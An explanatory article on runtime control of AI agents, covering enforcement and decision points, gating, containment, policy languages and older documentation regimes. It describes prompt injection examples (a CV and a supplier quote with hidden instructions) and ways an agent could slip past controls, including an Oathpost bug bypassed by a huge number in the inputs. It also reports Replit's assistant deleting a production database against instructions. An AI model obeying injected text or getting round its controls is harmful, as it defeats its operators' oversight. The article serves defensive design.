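# Runtime governance of AI agents: what standards bodies and platforms require and enforce

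## What does it mean to govern an AI agent while it runs?

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions through software tools in pursuit of a goal. Unlike a chatbot that produces text for a person to read, an agent can send an email, change a database record or make a payment itself. Runtime governance means using mechanisms that can check, block, limit or undo those actions while the agent is working. It exists alongside an older approach that relies on written records, such as model cards (a developer's published description of a model and its limits) and impact assessments (a study of whom a system might harm). Koch (2026) points out in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* that a company can meet the terms of a governance framework and still run an agent with no meaningful controls on what it does.

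Official definitions of an agent differ little. The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software", the code that equips the model with tools. Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom add, in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), that such systems pursue loosely specified goals, make long plans and work without a person continuously stepping in. Runtime controls usually attach to the scaffolding, not to the model.

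### One task, step by step

A procurement agent like the one in Koch's case study can search supplier catalogues, compare quotes and draft purchase orders. Suppose an employee asks it to order twenty laptops. The scaffolding software sends the model this request and a list of the available tools. The model can only produce text, so it writes a structured request, known as a *tool call*, to run the catalogue search with certain search terms. The software runs the search, adds the results to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. The model next requests quotes from three suppliers, then requests a purchase order for €18,000 with the cheapest, and finally writes a message telling the employee that the laptops are on their way.

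In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of its coding agent, OpenAI describes this cycle as the core of every AI agent and says it repeats until the model stops issuing tool calls and writes a message to the user instead. Anthropic's developer documentation describes each call to a customer's own tools as a round trip, because the model cannot run the customer's code. Ordinary software holds each request before executing it and can refuse it. Runtime control depends on this chance to refuse, which the customer does not always have. Some tools run on the AI provider's side, and the customer's software typically sees those calls only after they have finished.

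### Why nobody can list the steps in advance

The ordered list of steps an agent has taken so far is its *execution path*. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give five reasons why a developer cannot fix that path before release:

- The same agent may take different paths on the same task.
- The model picks its tools, and the inputs to them, as it goes.
- The number of steps varies, from a handful to thousands in the authors' experience.
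- An agent that can run code can write itself new tools. (The authors thought that most business agents in early 2026 lacked free rein to do this.)
- Agents hand work to one another, so one agent's path can depend on another's.

Their paper has no experiments, but others have measured how much paths vary. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and booking a meeting with its sender. The simulated tools always gave the same output for the same input, so any difference between runs came from the model. The average consistency score was 0.87, where 1 means that every run called the same tools in the same order. The inputs to those tools (dates, search terms, the wording of messages) agreed less, at 0.69, and only at 0.52 when the request was vague. Varying inputs did not make a task more likely to fail, and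 Yagubyan calls the variation benign. That is fair for finishing the task, but less reassuring for someone writing a spending rule, because the inputs to a payment are the amount and the recipient.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found more variation between runs. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and ran each task five times, with the model's sampling randomness set to zero wherever the provider allowed it. Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order, and agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The order of steps looked steadier in Yagubyan's study, probably because its tasks took two or three tool calls on average, while Rabanser and colleagues included open-ended web research. Neither study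 covers the newest models, but two years of rapid gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability, so it would be unwise to count on the variation disappearing.

A reviewer often cannot judge an agent's actions one at a time. Reading a customer database is harmless on its own, and so is sending an email to an outside address, but an agent that reads the database and then sends the email may be leaking data. Kaptein and colleagues argue that many of the violations organisations care about have this form and cannot be detected by inspecting either step alone.

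A developer can decide in advance which tools an agent has. An agent with no payment tool cannot pay anyone unless it can write code that makes the payment another way.

### Permissions, hidden instructions and checkpoints

*Least privilege* is the rule that an agent gets only the access its task needs. A calendar bot breaks this rule if it can read everyone's meetings, not just those of the person asking. *Delegation* means that a person or agent passes limited authority to another agent, as when the procurement agent asks a second agent to compare quotes. Delegation makes permissions harder to reason about because two agents can each stay within their own limits and still break a rule together. For example, Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank whose advisory agent has seen confidential deal data and then passes a task to a trading agent on the other side of an information barrier.

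*Prompt injection* is text placed in material an agent reads in order to redirect the agent's behaviour. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, from December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve it for interview. This can work because a language model processes instructions and data as one stream of text, with no built-in boundary between them. David C thinks the flaw may never be fully fixed, and advises developers to put safeguards that do not rely on a language model around the system's actions, instead of only trying to keep malicious text out. This is one of the best arguments for runtime control. In the laptop order, a supplier could hide such a line in its quote, and nobody writing a document before release could have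 anticipated the wording.

The *enforcement point* is where software intercepts a tool call and can block it. The *decision point* is the component that applies the rules and sends instructions to the enforcement point. Both terms come from the older field of access control, and NIST's *Glossary* for its zero-trust security guide defines them similarly. In the laptop example, the enforcement point would sit between the model's request for a purchase order and the ordering system, and the decision point would look up the spending limit.

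Researchers and developers disagree about how close these parts should be to the agent. Juraj Mavračić, the founding director of Symbiotic Dynamics, argues in *Governing AI that actually listens* that central platforms cannot keep up with thousands of agents spread over many networks, and that each agent should carry and enforce its own rules. Kaptein and two colleagues want the check outside the agent, because an agent that can write code could in principle write code that bypasses its own guardrails. Two of the three are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company that develops an external checking engine. Mavračić's point about scale is a reason to put the check near the agent, but not under its control. A separate program on the same machine would answer both concerns.

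### Five levels of control

Five levels describe most of the differences in what controls do about an action. The table applies each level to the laptop order, using a rule from Koch's case study that purchases above €5,000 need human approval.

| Level | What the control does | In the laptop order |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Writes down a limit | The purchasing policy requires a manager's approval above €5,000 |
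| Record | Logs the action | The system stores the amount, the supplier and the time of the order |
| Detect | Raises an alert | A monitor spots an €18,000 order without approval and notifies the finance team |
| Gate | Decides before the action takes effect | The software holds the order until a manager approves it |
| Contain | Stops the agent, withdraws its access or reverses its actions | An administrator suspends the agent's account and cancels the order |

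The labels are a convenient way to compare texts and products, and a single text may span several levels. For example, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend readable logs of tool use, anomaly detection, human approval for high-impact actions and ways to roll a system back. Koch uses the term "runtime guardrail" only for mechanisms that allow, deny, delay, escalate or reshape an action during execution, which excludes documents and later audits.

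An instruction to the model, such as "never order above €5,000 without approval", is a written limit rather than a gate. It makes a bad order less likely but doesn't block one the model requests anyway. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

Containment is also difficult because some actions cannot be undone. A company can cancel a laptop order, for example, but cannot unsend an email. The effects that remain after an agent is stopped also depend on which steps it took and in what order. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent handling a customer refund that sometimes completes three kinds of action and sometimes only pays the refund. It notes that different orders of steps fail differently if the agent is interrupted midway. In January 2026, NIST was still asking companies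 how far they had got with undoing unwanted actions in practice.

### Monitoring and enforcement

Record and detect together make up *monitoring*, which tells people what an agent has done. Gate and contain make up *enforcement*, which changes what the agent does or can do next. The difference lies largely in timing. Kaptein and colleagues separate systems that evaluate an action before it executes, which can prevent a violation, from systems that read the logs afterwards, which can only find one. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes checking in advance in its plainest form: a monitor suspends the tool call, works out what state the system would be in if the call went through, and compares that state with the policy. If the policy forbids it, the monitor blocks the call and sends the agent an explanation so that it can try something else. (Despite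 its name, a "monitor" in this sense enforces.)

Monitoring alone is a weak control for agents because they can act faster than people can read alerts, and because an accurate log can still mislead. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in its workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. Every log entry shows a trusted agent taking permitted actions, so the investigation starts late.

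Monitoring is still necessary, and it is often the only option for a company that uses an outside agent service, which may supply logs but no way to intercept a call. It can also give early warning. David C notes that attackers will probably need several attempts to get an injection right, so a series of failed tool calls may be a sign that an attack is being prepared.

Detection and containment overlap when an alert triggers an automatic stop. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend anomaly detection that can "trigger alerts or pauses", and also rules that automatically cut an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a paper on robots, lists "anomaly-triggered interruption" among the functions of a runtime control layer. It makes sense to classify such a mechanism by what happens if no person responds. If the alert waits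 in an inbox, the mechanism detects. If the software pauses the agent or withdraws its access, the mechanism contains, although the action that set off the alarm may already have taken effect. The mechanism is a gate only if its check finishes before the tool call goes through.

### From draft to binding, from preview to default

A control's strength is separate from whether anyone has to use it. The texts that describe controls range from draft through voluntary and certifiable to binding. A *draft* may still change. Koch cites a February 2026 NIST paper on identity and authorization for agents that is labelled "Initial Public Draft". NIST's request for information is at an even earlier stage, since NIST is only asking questions. A *voluntary* text, such as the six agencies' guidance, is finished, but nobody has to follow it. A *certifiable* text contains requirements against which an auditor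 can issue a certificate. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, is certifiable, but the certificate covers the organisation's management system and does not show that a given agent has a gate. A *binding* text has legal force.

Whether a provision is binding does not determine the level of control it calls for. The European Union's AI Act is binding, and its Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically in logs. The six agencies recommend gates and containment, but a company may ignore their advice without penalty.

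The corresponding scale for a product runs from preview to available to on by default. A feature in *preview* is open for trial, but the vendor may still change or withdraw it. An *available* feature is finished, but it protects only the customers who switch it on and configure it. A feature that is *on by default* works unless someone turns it off. Whether it blocks actions also depends on its mode. Kaptein and colleagues advise companies to run new rules first in a flag-only mode, in which the software checks whether an action breaks a rule and logs the result without acting on it. In that mode, a product sold as a gate only records, or detects if someone has connected the log to an alert.

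## What did model cards, impact assessments and management standards ask for?

Before agents became common, most AI systems scored, classified or recommended, and a person or an ordinary program acted on the result. Regulators and researchers worried mainly that such a system would treat some groups badly and that nobody outside the developer would know. They responded with descriptions of models, questionnaires about planned uses, and rules for managing the organisations involved. These are *documentation regimes*, which an organisation satisfies mainly by producing and keeping written records. Some also contain duties that apply while a system is running, and a fair comparison with runtime controls has to count those.

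### Describing a model

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that developers publish a record of one to two pages with each trained model. Researchers had found that commercial face recognition systems made disproportionate errors on marginalised groups, and these errors came to light only after the systems were in use. The proposed card has nine sections:

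- Model details, such as the developer, version and licence
- Intended use, including uses that are out of scope
- Factors that may affect performance, such as a person's age or the type of camera
- Metrics
- Evaluation data
- Training data
- Quantitative analyses, meaning the test results
- Ethical considerations
- Caveats and recommendations

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" (Mitchell et al.) asked developers to break down test results by group, and by combinations such as age and gender, because a good average can hide poor results for some people. One example card, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, gives four error rates by age and gender and lists the lack of analysis by race or skin type as a caveat.

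Large developers now publish a longer document, usually called a *system card*, with each major model. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023. A system card typically reports tests for dangerous abilities and misuse, and describes the safeguards around the model. It is more useful than the original model card to a company planning to deploy an agent, since it may include how often the model obeys injected instructions. But the developer writes it before release and cannot know which tools and permissions each customer will give the agent.

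### Scoring a system before launch

An impact assessment starts from a planned use. Canada has one of the most precise versions. Its federal rules on automated decisions cover about 97 institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, and new systems have had to comply since April 2020. The rules apply to systems that make or support an administrative decision about a client, such as whether someone receives a benefit, so an agent that orders office laptops would probably fall outside them.

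The department in charge fills in a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which works as follows:

1. The department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about data (55 points) and about impact (52 points) carry the most weight. The impact questions include how long the effects of a decision last and whether anyone can reverse them.
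2. It answers 41 questions about mitigation, worth up to 77 points. These cover matters such as consultation, audit trails and privacy.
3. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score. Below that threshold it deducts nothing.
4. The resulting percentage sets the impact level: Level I up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75% and Level IV above that.

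The level then determines many of the department's duties. The table shows some of them, from the April 2023 text of the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice plus a description of how the system works | Notice plus a description of how the system works |
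| Final decision | The system may decide alone | The system may decide alone | A person must decide | A person must decide |
| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's deputy head | The Treasury Board |

Suppose a system scores 90 risk points, which is 53% of the maximum and puts it at Level III. If the department also earns 62 mitigation points, the score drops to 76.5, or 45%, and the system moves to Level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. This is reasonable if the mitigation measures are real, but a human check on every decision can then depend on how a department fills in a form. The tool also instructs departments to pick the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer, so an unknown risk is scored as a low one.

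Expert review is the main safeguard against bad answers. The Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) tells reviewers to check the department's responses first and not to continue until the department has dealt with any discrepancies. Level I systems get no such review, so if a department wrongly scores its system at Level I, the people most likely to notice the mistake won't review it.

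Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and publish the result. They must update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. Even so, *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a critique of Canada's public register of government AI systems, classes the assessment as primarily an advance check. The government has moved some way towards checking systems in use. Amendments made in June 2025 strengthened testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. A draft of the changes, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), would have departments record complaints, unexpected impacts and cases where staff overrule the system, and use these records to correct the system.

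Organisations outside the Canadian government can use ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard on AI system impact assessment published in May 2025. It offers guidance on when to assess a system, who should do it and what to document, but it does not include a score or set duties based on the result. An organisation may decide to assess only the systems it considers high-risk, as long as it documents how it defines "high-risk".

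The advice most relevant to agents, in ISO/IEC's final draft from January 2025, is to consider a new assessment when the system's use, data, performance or operating environment changes, and to complete it before making the change. Under this advice, a company should consider reassessing its procurement agent before giving it a payment tool. An agent that writes itself a new tool halfway through a task changes too quickly for this procedure.

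### Managing the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies to a whole organisation or a defined part of it. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces the international text in full. Senior managers must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation must then assess its risks and the possible effects of its AI systems on people, choose controls, audit itself at planned intervals and correct what goes wrong. Davies explains in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* that an organisation must implement these requirements to be certified.

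The standard is much less strict about which controls an organisation chooses. An annex lists reference controls, but an organisation does not have to use them all and may design its own. The organisation must write a *statement of applicability*, which names the controls it considers necessary and justifies what it has included and left out. Two certified companies may therefore have very different controls.

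Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company in the laptop example decides for itself whether purchases need a gate. If its risk assessment concludes that software must hold any purchase above €5,000, the company must put that control in place and monitor whether it works. A missing hold would then be a failure that the company has to correct. But if the company concludes that a monthly review of purchases is enough, and can justify this, it could earn the same certificate without any gate.

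NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* is voluntary, and NIST is revising it. Its central chapter, *AI RMF Core* (2023), lists desirable outcomes under four functions. *Govern* covers policies and responsibilities, *map* covers the context and likely effects of a system, *measure* covers testing and monitoring, and *manage* covers what the organisation does about the risks it finds. Organisations can select from the list, which NIST does not intend as a checklist.

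### Which duties already applied during operation?

The table compares what these texts call for once a system is in use.

| Text | Monitoring | When something goes wrong | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | None | A contact for questions | None, though the card lists unsuitable uses |
| Canada's directive (April 2023 text) | Scheduled checks on outcomes, and records of decisions | Ways for clients to challenge a decision | A person makes the final decision at Levels III and IV |
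| ISO/IEC 42005 | Review of the assessment | Reassessment when use or performance changes | People responsible for the assessment |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation decides what to monitor and when | Correct the failure, deal with its consequences and look for similar ones | Depends on the controls the organisation chooses |
| NIST's framework | Monitoring of the system's behaviour in production | Respond, recover and, if necessary, switch the system off | Documented processes for oversight |

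The older texts ask for more than paperwork. On the five-level scale, Canada's requirement for a human decision is a gate. NIST's framework reaches containment. One item, reproduced in Mondaq's *Implementing the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, calls for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems. Another asks organisations to show that a system can fail safely, and mentions real-time monitoring and response times. ISO/IEC 42001's reference controls include keeping event logs while a system is in use and planning how to tell users about incidents.

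These texts mainly fall short in detail. They cover a system or a decision about a person, whereas an agent acts through individual tool calls. Canada's directive requires points of human intervention before a Level III or IV decision, but the department chooses where to put them. An agent preparing a benefit decision could query several databases and email the claimant before it reached a point of human intervention. NIST's item on deactivation sets no time limit, so a company could meet it with an administrator who is available only during office hours, which would be little help if the agent malfunctioned at night.

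### How well have organisations complied?

Compliance has been uneven, and legal requirements alone have not fixed it. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024), the largest study of model cards, covered Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In October 2022 the site hosted 74,970 model repositories, of which 32,111 (43%) had a card. The repositories with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so the models people used usually came with some documentation. Many cards had gaps, most often in the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation.

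Those figures predate ChatGPT. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards from the same site. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, but only about 60% listed out-of-scope uses, and about 20% discussed how to interpret the model's workings. Developers may be reporting evaluations more often than in 2022, but the newer sample is small and the categories are different. The missing out-of-scope uses matter most to anyone deploying an agent, because they are the closest thing in a model card to a limit on what the agent may do.

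New York City's Local Law 144 places a binding duty on employers that use automated tools to screen candidates. They must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and, as *Pramana* (2026) describes, notify candidates ten business days in advance. Penalties start at $500 for a first violation, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026). The audit centres on the *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate for the group with the highest rate. If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75.

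Few employers published anything at first. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of nineteen audits in the six months after the law took effect in July 2023. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and they found audit reports from 18 and the required notices from 13. Because the law largely lets each employer decide whether its tool is covered, an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or was exempt. Both counts come from the law's first year and may understate what employers do now.

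*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules for published audits do not settle whether the auditor should test the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it. The law also requires nothing further of an employer whose audit finds a disparity.

The best measure of disclosure by the largest developers is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 indicators. It began in October 2023 with ten companies. For the second edition, in May 2024, fourteen companies submitted reports, and some disclosed information they had not published before. But *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that the average score had fallen from 58 to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall probably comes from new indicators and newly included companies, so it does not measure precisely how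 much disclosure declined. Companies were especially secretive about their training data and how people use their models after release. A separate project, the AI Agent Index, collects similar information about deployed agents.

### What documents can and cannot do

Documentation can be useful even when the records are incomplete. Mitchell and her co-authors argued that model cards would let buyers compare models on more than overall accuracy, and would help people harmed by a model seek a remedy. Canada's directive makes a named senior official responsible for each system and requires departments to explain decisions to the people affected. A claimant who wants to appeal needs that explanation, and a log entry showing that the software followed its rules would not be enough.

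Documentation can also reveal harms that a gate would miss. If a hiring agent favours one group, the disparity may appear only in a bias audit, which compares selection rates across many candidates. *Pramana* proposes that systems produce evidence about each candidate as they run, so that auditors need not reconstruct the scoring from logs afterwards. Someone would still have to carry out the audits and act on the results.

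The main objection is that a document cannot make a system behave as described. The second example card in Mitchell and colleagues' paper covers a program that detects toxic comments, and it lists fully automated moderation as a use the developer does not intend. The card would not prevent a website from connecting the program to software that deletes comments. The paper acknowledges that a card's accuracy depends on the honesty of the people who write it, and recommends other checks alongside it, such as outside audits and adversarial testing.

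Documents lead to enforcement when someone with authority acts on them. Canada's Treasury Board can refuse to approve a Level IV system, and a company can decline to buy a model whose card leaves out the limitations. People make these decisions before launch or at a scheduled review, so they do not stop an €18,000 laptop order that an agent places between reviews.

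## How does a control stop or change an agent's action?

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) gives one of the fullest accounts of how software can intercept a tool call such as the €18,000 laptop order. AARM is an independent researcher's open specification for runtime control software, and no company has to follow it. Several other designs from 2025 and 2026 use much the same steps but differ in where they put the check and what their rules can express.

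### One intercepted call

The laptop order would go through six steps:

1. The model proposes a call to the purchasing tool, with a supplier, a quantity and a price of €18,000.
2. The enforcement point intercepts the call and holds it.
3. The control software gathers context, such as whom the agent is working for and what it has done so far.
4. The decision point checks the call and its context against the rules.
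5. The enforcement point carries out the decision.
6. The software records the call, the decision, the reason and the outcome.

The third step goes furthest beyond an ordinary permission check. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) tested Oathpost, a control system Shaw designed. Oathpost's decision point receives the agent's role and identity, the tool, the inputs, the destination and counts of recent calls. AARM adds the user's original request and labels for the sensitivity of any data the agent has read. If the employee had asked only for a price comparison, a €3,000 order would still be within the spending limit, but a decision point with the original request could detect that nobody had asked for a purchase.

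AARM requires software to support five decisions:

- Allow: the call runs unchanged.
- Deny: the call never reaches the tool.
- Modify: the call runs with different inputs. Oathpost, for example, can have an access key removed from a request before it leaves.
- Step up: the call waits for a person to approve it.
- Defer: the call waits for missing information.

Under AARM, software must defer a call when a rule depends on context the session does not yet contain, or when two rules of equal priority conflict. If the information never arrives, the software must deny the call by default. Later calls that need the deferred call's result must also wait, but unrelated work can continue.

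If the decision point crashes or doesn't respond, the enforcement point can either refuse the call (*fail closed*) or let it through (*fail open*). AARM forbids failing open, and Kaptein and colleagues consider failing closed the only acceptable default where regulation demands guarantees. However, when controls fail closed, an outage in the control software halts every agent that depends on it.

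Oathpost fails open by default and raises an alert, even for agents in its "enforce" mode. Shaw found a bug in one of its enforcement points, which could not process whole numbers of 2^53 (about nine quadrillion) or more and so never consulted the decision point about calls that contained one. Under the default setting, Oathpost did not stop these calls or record a decision about them, so only the coding agent's own permission checks applied. An agent could have avoided the policy by adding one such number to its inputs.

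The record in the last step has to be reliable enough to use in a dispute. Each entry in Oathpost's log includes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of the entry before it, so an auditor can detect later changes. An auditor also needs to know which rules were in force. In *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) built a prototype that stores a hash of the whole rule set with every decision. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a detailed log collects the same sensitive data that the rules protect. They suggest keeping the decisions widely available to auditors and restricting access to the contents of each call.

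### Where can software intercept the call?

An enforcement point outside the agent is usually harder to bypass, but it has less information about what a call means. The table combines Errico's comparison with Shaw's.

| Place | What the software can observe | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent framework | The user's request, the conversation, and every tool and input | Calls from code that the developer did not connect to the check |
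| Gateway in front of the tools | Tool names, inputs and results | Direct web requests, shell commands, and the user's request unless someone passes it on |
| Network proxy | The destination and parts of the message | Changes to local files, and who delegated the task |
| Operating system | File, process and network activity, however the agent starts it | The purpose of the activity, and the contents of encrypted traffic |
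| Hook in a vendor's service | Whatever the vendor passes on | Whatever the vendor leaves out |

A *hook* is a point at which a program runs outside code before it continues. Companies that use a vendor-hosted agent usually control none of the first four places, so they depend on the vendor's hooks. Coding agents that run on a developer's own machine may also offer hooks, and Oathpost's bug was in the software behind one.

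Many gateways use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting agents to tools. A gateway is effective only if the agent can't reach the tools another way. *Mandato* (2026) proposes that tool servers accept connections only from the gateway, so an agent that tries to contact a server directly gets no answer.

A rule can also fail because the enforcement point never supplies the information it needs. Shaw ran 1,540 test cases against one policy. The network proxy could carry 1,173 of them to the decision point, but the MCP gateway could carry only 345. Most of the gateway's shortfall came from the setup of the test software, and other control systems may behave differently, but an operator could easily make the same mistake. If a company lists the internet addresses its agents may contact, then installs a gateway that does not report addresses, Oathpost marks the rule "not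 applicable" and allows the call. The company then has no control over destinations, even though its policy is correct and its decision point works.

Checks on tool inputs also leave a gap because a tool may do more than its inputs suggest. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes a malicious tool that passes inspection and then starts other programs. The paper's solution uses two checks. The first evaluates the call's purpose and works out which system operations the tool should need. The second enforces that list in the kernel, the core of the operating system, before the tool starts. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that enforcement code in the kernel is harder for a compromised agent to tamper with because it runs outside the agent's own process.

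Errico argues that software in the kernel cannot determine whether a combination of actions breaks a rule, and does not let a product claim AARM compliance on kernel checks alone. Later work suggests this argument is too strong. *ActPlane* (2026) enforces some rules that span several events from within the operating system, and *ContractWarden* (2026) can restrict outgoing traffic after an agent reads a particular file, even if the data passes through another file first. Errico is still right that the kernel has no information about what the user asked for. ActPlane leaves rules about content to other tools, and by design covers only 45% of the policies in the paper's own collection. A company that controls its own machines would do best to check calls at a gateway or in the framework, and use the kernel to catch actions that bypass that check.

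### What kinds of rule can the decision point apply?

A rule is *deterministic* if the same inputs always produce the same answer, so an auditor can rerun a decision and confirm it. Permission lists, rules in policy languages, deontic rules and limits on data flow are normally deterministic. Human approval is not, and neither are most checks that ask a language model for a judgement. A deterministic rule can still give the wrong answer. If someone has labelled a confidential file as public, the rule will allow it to be shared every time.

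The simplest rule is a permission list, which names the tools an agent may use. *Governed MCP* (2026) bases its version on trust, so a program of unknown origin cannot run system commands, whatever the inputs. A permission list is easy to check but cannot distinguish a €50 order from an €18,000 one.

Policy languages add conditions to the rules about what an agent may do. Two common ones are Cedar and Rego, the language of a decision engine called Open Policy Agent. In the design in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a gateway sends the engine information about the agent, the user, the tool, the inputs and the session. A rule can then, for example, allow purchases below €5,000 for staff in one department. When Cedar rules conflict, a rule that forbids an action always overrides one that permits it. Neither language collects the history of a session, so a rule about earlier actions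 works only if other software supplies that history.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for agent rules, each with a trigger, a check and a response. In the paper's example, a money transfer triggers the rule, which checks whether the recipient is outside the user's family and, if so, asks the user. A rule can also stop the agent, run a predefined action or have the model examine its own plan, though this last response is not deterministic. AgentSpec hooks into LangChain, a popular agent framework, before a tool call, after the result arrives and when the agent finishes.

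The checks in AgentSpec are short programs that return true or false, and a rule works only as well as its check. One example in the paper looks for a delete command in the code an agent wants to run. A check that searched only for the text of that command would miss code that deleted files in another way.

#### Rules about order and time

Some rules require events to happen in a certain order. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that includes a checker for sequences of events. Its other five parts are a risk score for each agent, a common format for recording events, permissions that change as the agent works, a detector for unusual behaviour, and graded containment. The framework was developed at the bank Barclays but does not necessarily reflect the bank's views.

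The sequence checker uses *finite-state machines*, which have a fixed set of states and move between them when certain events occur. For a bank transfer, the machine starts as idle and moves to "pending approval" when the agent calls the transfer tool. If a manager approves within 60 seconds, the machine moves to an accepting state. If not, it can report a violation. Unless other software holds the transfer during those 60 seconds, the rule only detects the violation and doesn't prevent it.

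*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses a similar machine that can also change the sequence. Depending on its state, the machine can allow, suppress or alter a call. It can also insert a request for the user's consent before a risky operation, even if the agent has tried to approve the operation itself.

#### Permissions, prohibitions and duties

*Deontic* rules come from the logic of duty and permission. Joshi and colleagues use four kinds: a permission, a prohibition, an obligation (something the agent must do) and a dispensation, which releases the agent from an obligation. Their payments example contains all four:

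- The agent may not make a high-value payment on its own.
- It may make one if the treasury authority named in the policy has approved it. An explicit priority lets this permission override the prohibition.
- After certain payments it must file a report with US financial authorities within 15 days.
- It need not file if the other party is legally exempt.

The rules can also refer to categories. If a policy forbids access to health information and a separate file defines genetic test results as health information, the policy covers those results without a new rule. If the policy instead listed each type of record, a new type would stay unprotected until someone added it.

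Joshi and colleagues say that Rego and Cedar have no built-in way to express an obligation. An author can work around this with a separate rule that checks for proof that the agent met the obligation, so the gap is partly a matter of convenience. Enforcing an obligation is also harder than creating one. The prototype always creates an obligation when it should, but it then attaches the obligation to the tool's result and leaves the agent to act on it. If the deadline passes, the software alerts someone. A company that wants to block an action until the obligation is met can sometimes reverse the order, replacing "notify the security chief after installing software" with "no installation without a notification on record". This does not work when the obligation is to report a payment, because the payment has to happen before it can be reported.

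#### Data, classifiers and people

Some controls track data from one action to the next and limit where it can go. In one AARM example, the control blocks email to outside addresses once the agent has read personal data. Such rules need reliable data labels. If data has no label and nothing else can classify it, AARM requires software to treat it as highly sensitive. This is safe, but it may block a lot of harmless work in a company that has labelled little of its data.

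Classifiers can judge things that are hard to put into exact rules, such as whether an action still fits the user's request. AARM suggests scoring how far the action and the request have drifted apart in meaning. Governed MCP first runs exact checks that take little compute, on the format of the call, the agent's trust level and its rate of calls, and sends only the calls that pass to a model-based classifier. A classifier's mistakes can weaken the rules that rely on it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that if a classifier labels a dangerous tool as harmless, a call to that tool may escape the rule meant to stop it.

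Kaptein and colleagues want the rules to stay deterministic, and treat a model's verdict as one more step in the agent's path. A rule can then block the call if, say, the verdict's risk score is above 0.8. An auditor can reproduce the rule's decision from the recorded score, even though the model might give a different score if run again.

Human approval depends on another rule to decide when to ask. AARM warns that reviewers faced with hundreds of requests start approving without reading, and that attackers can forge an approval message so that a person sees one action and the software runs another. Mandato displays the proposed call next to the clause that triggered the review, which gives the reviewer a specific question, such as whether this order deserves an exception to a €5,000 limit.

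### Rules about the whole path

Kaptein and colleagues describe all these rules with one function:

**π(A, P, s, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1**

- A is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose and owner.
- P is the path so far. Each step has a type, an input and an output.
- s is the action the agent proposes next. It has a type and an input, but no output yet.
- Σ is the state shared across the organisation, such as which agents have read which kinds of data.

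The function returns the probability that the proposed action would violate the rule. It is deterministic, so the same four inputs always give the same probability.

A permission list uses only the agent A and the type of action s. It returns 0 if the agent may take that type of action and 1 if it may not. A spending limit also uses the amount in s. Neither result depends on what the agent did earlier, so these single-call rules are a special case of path rules.

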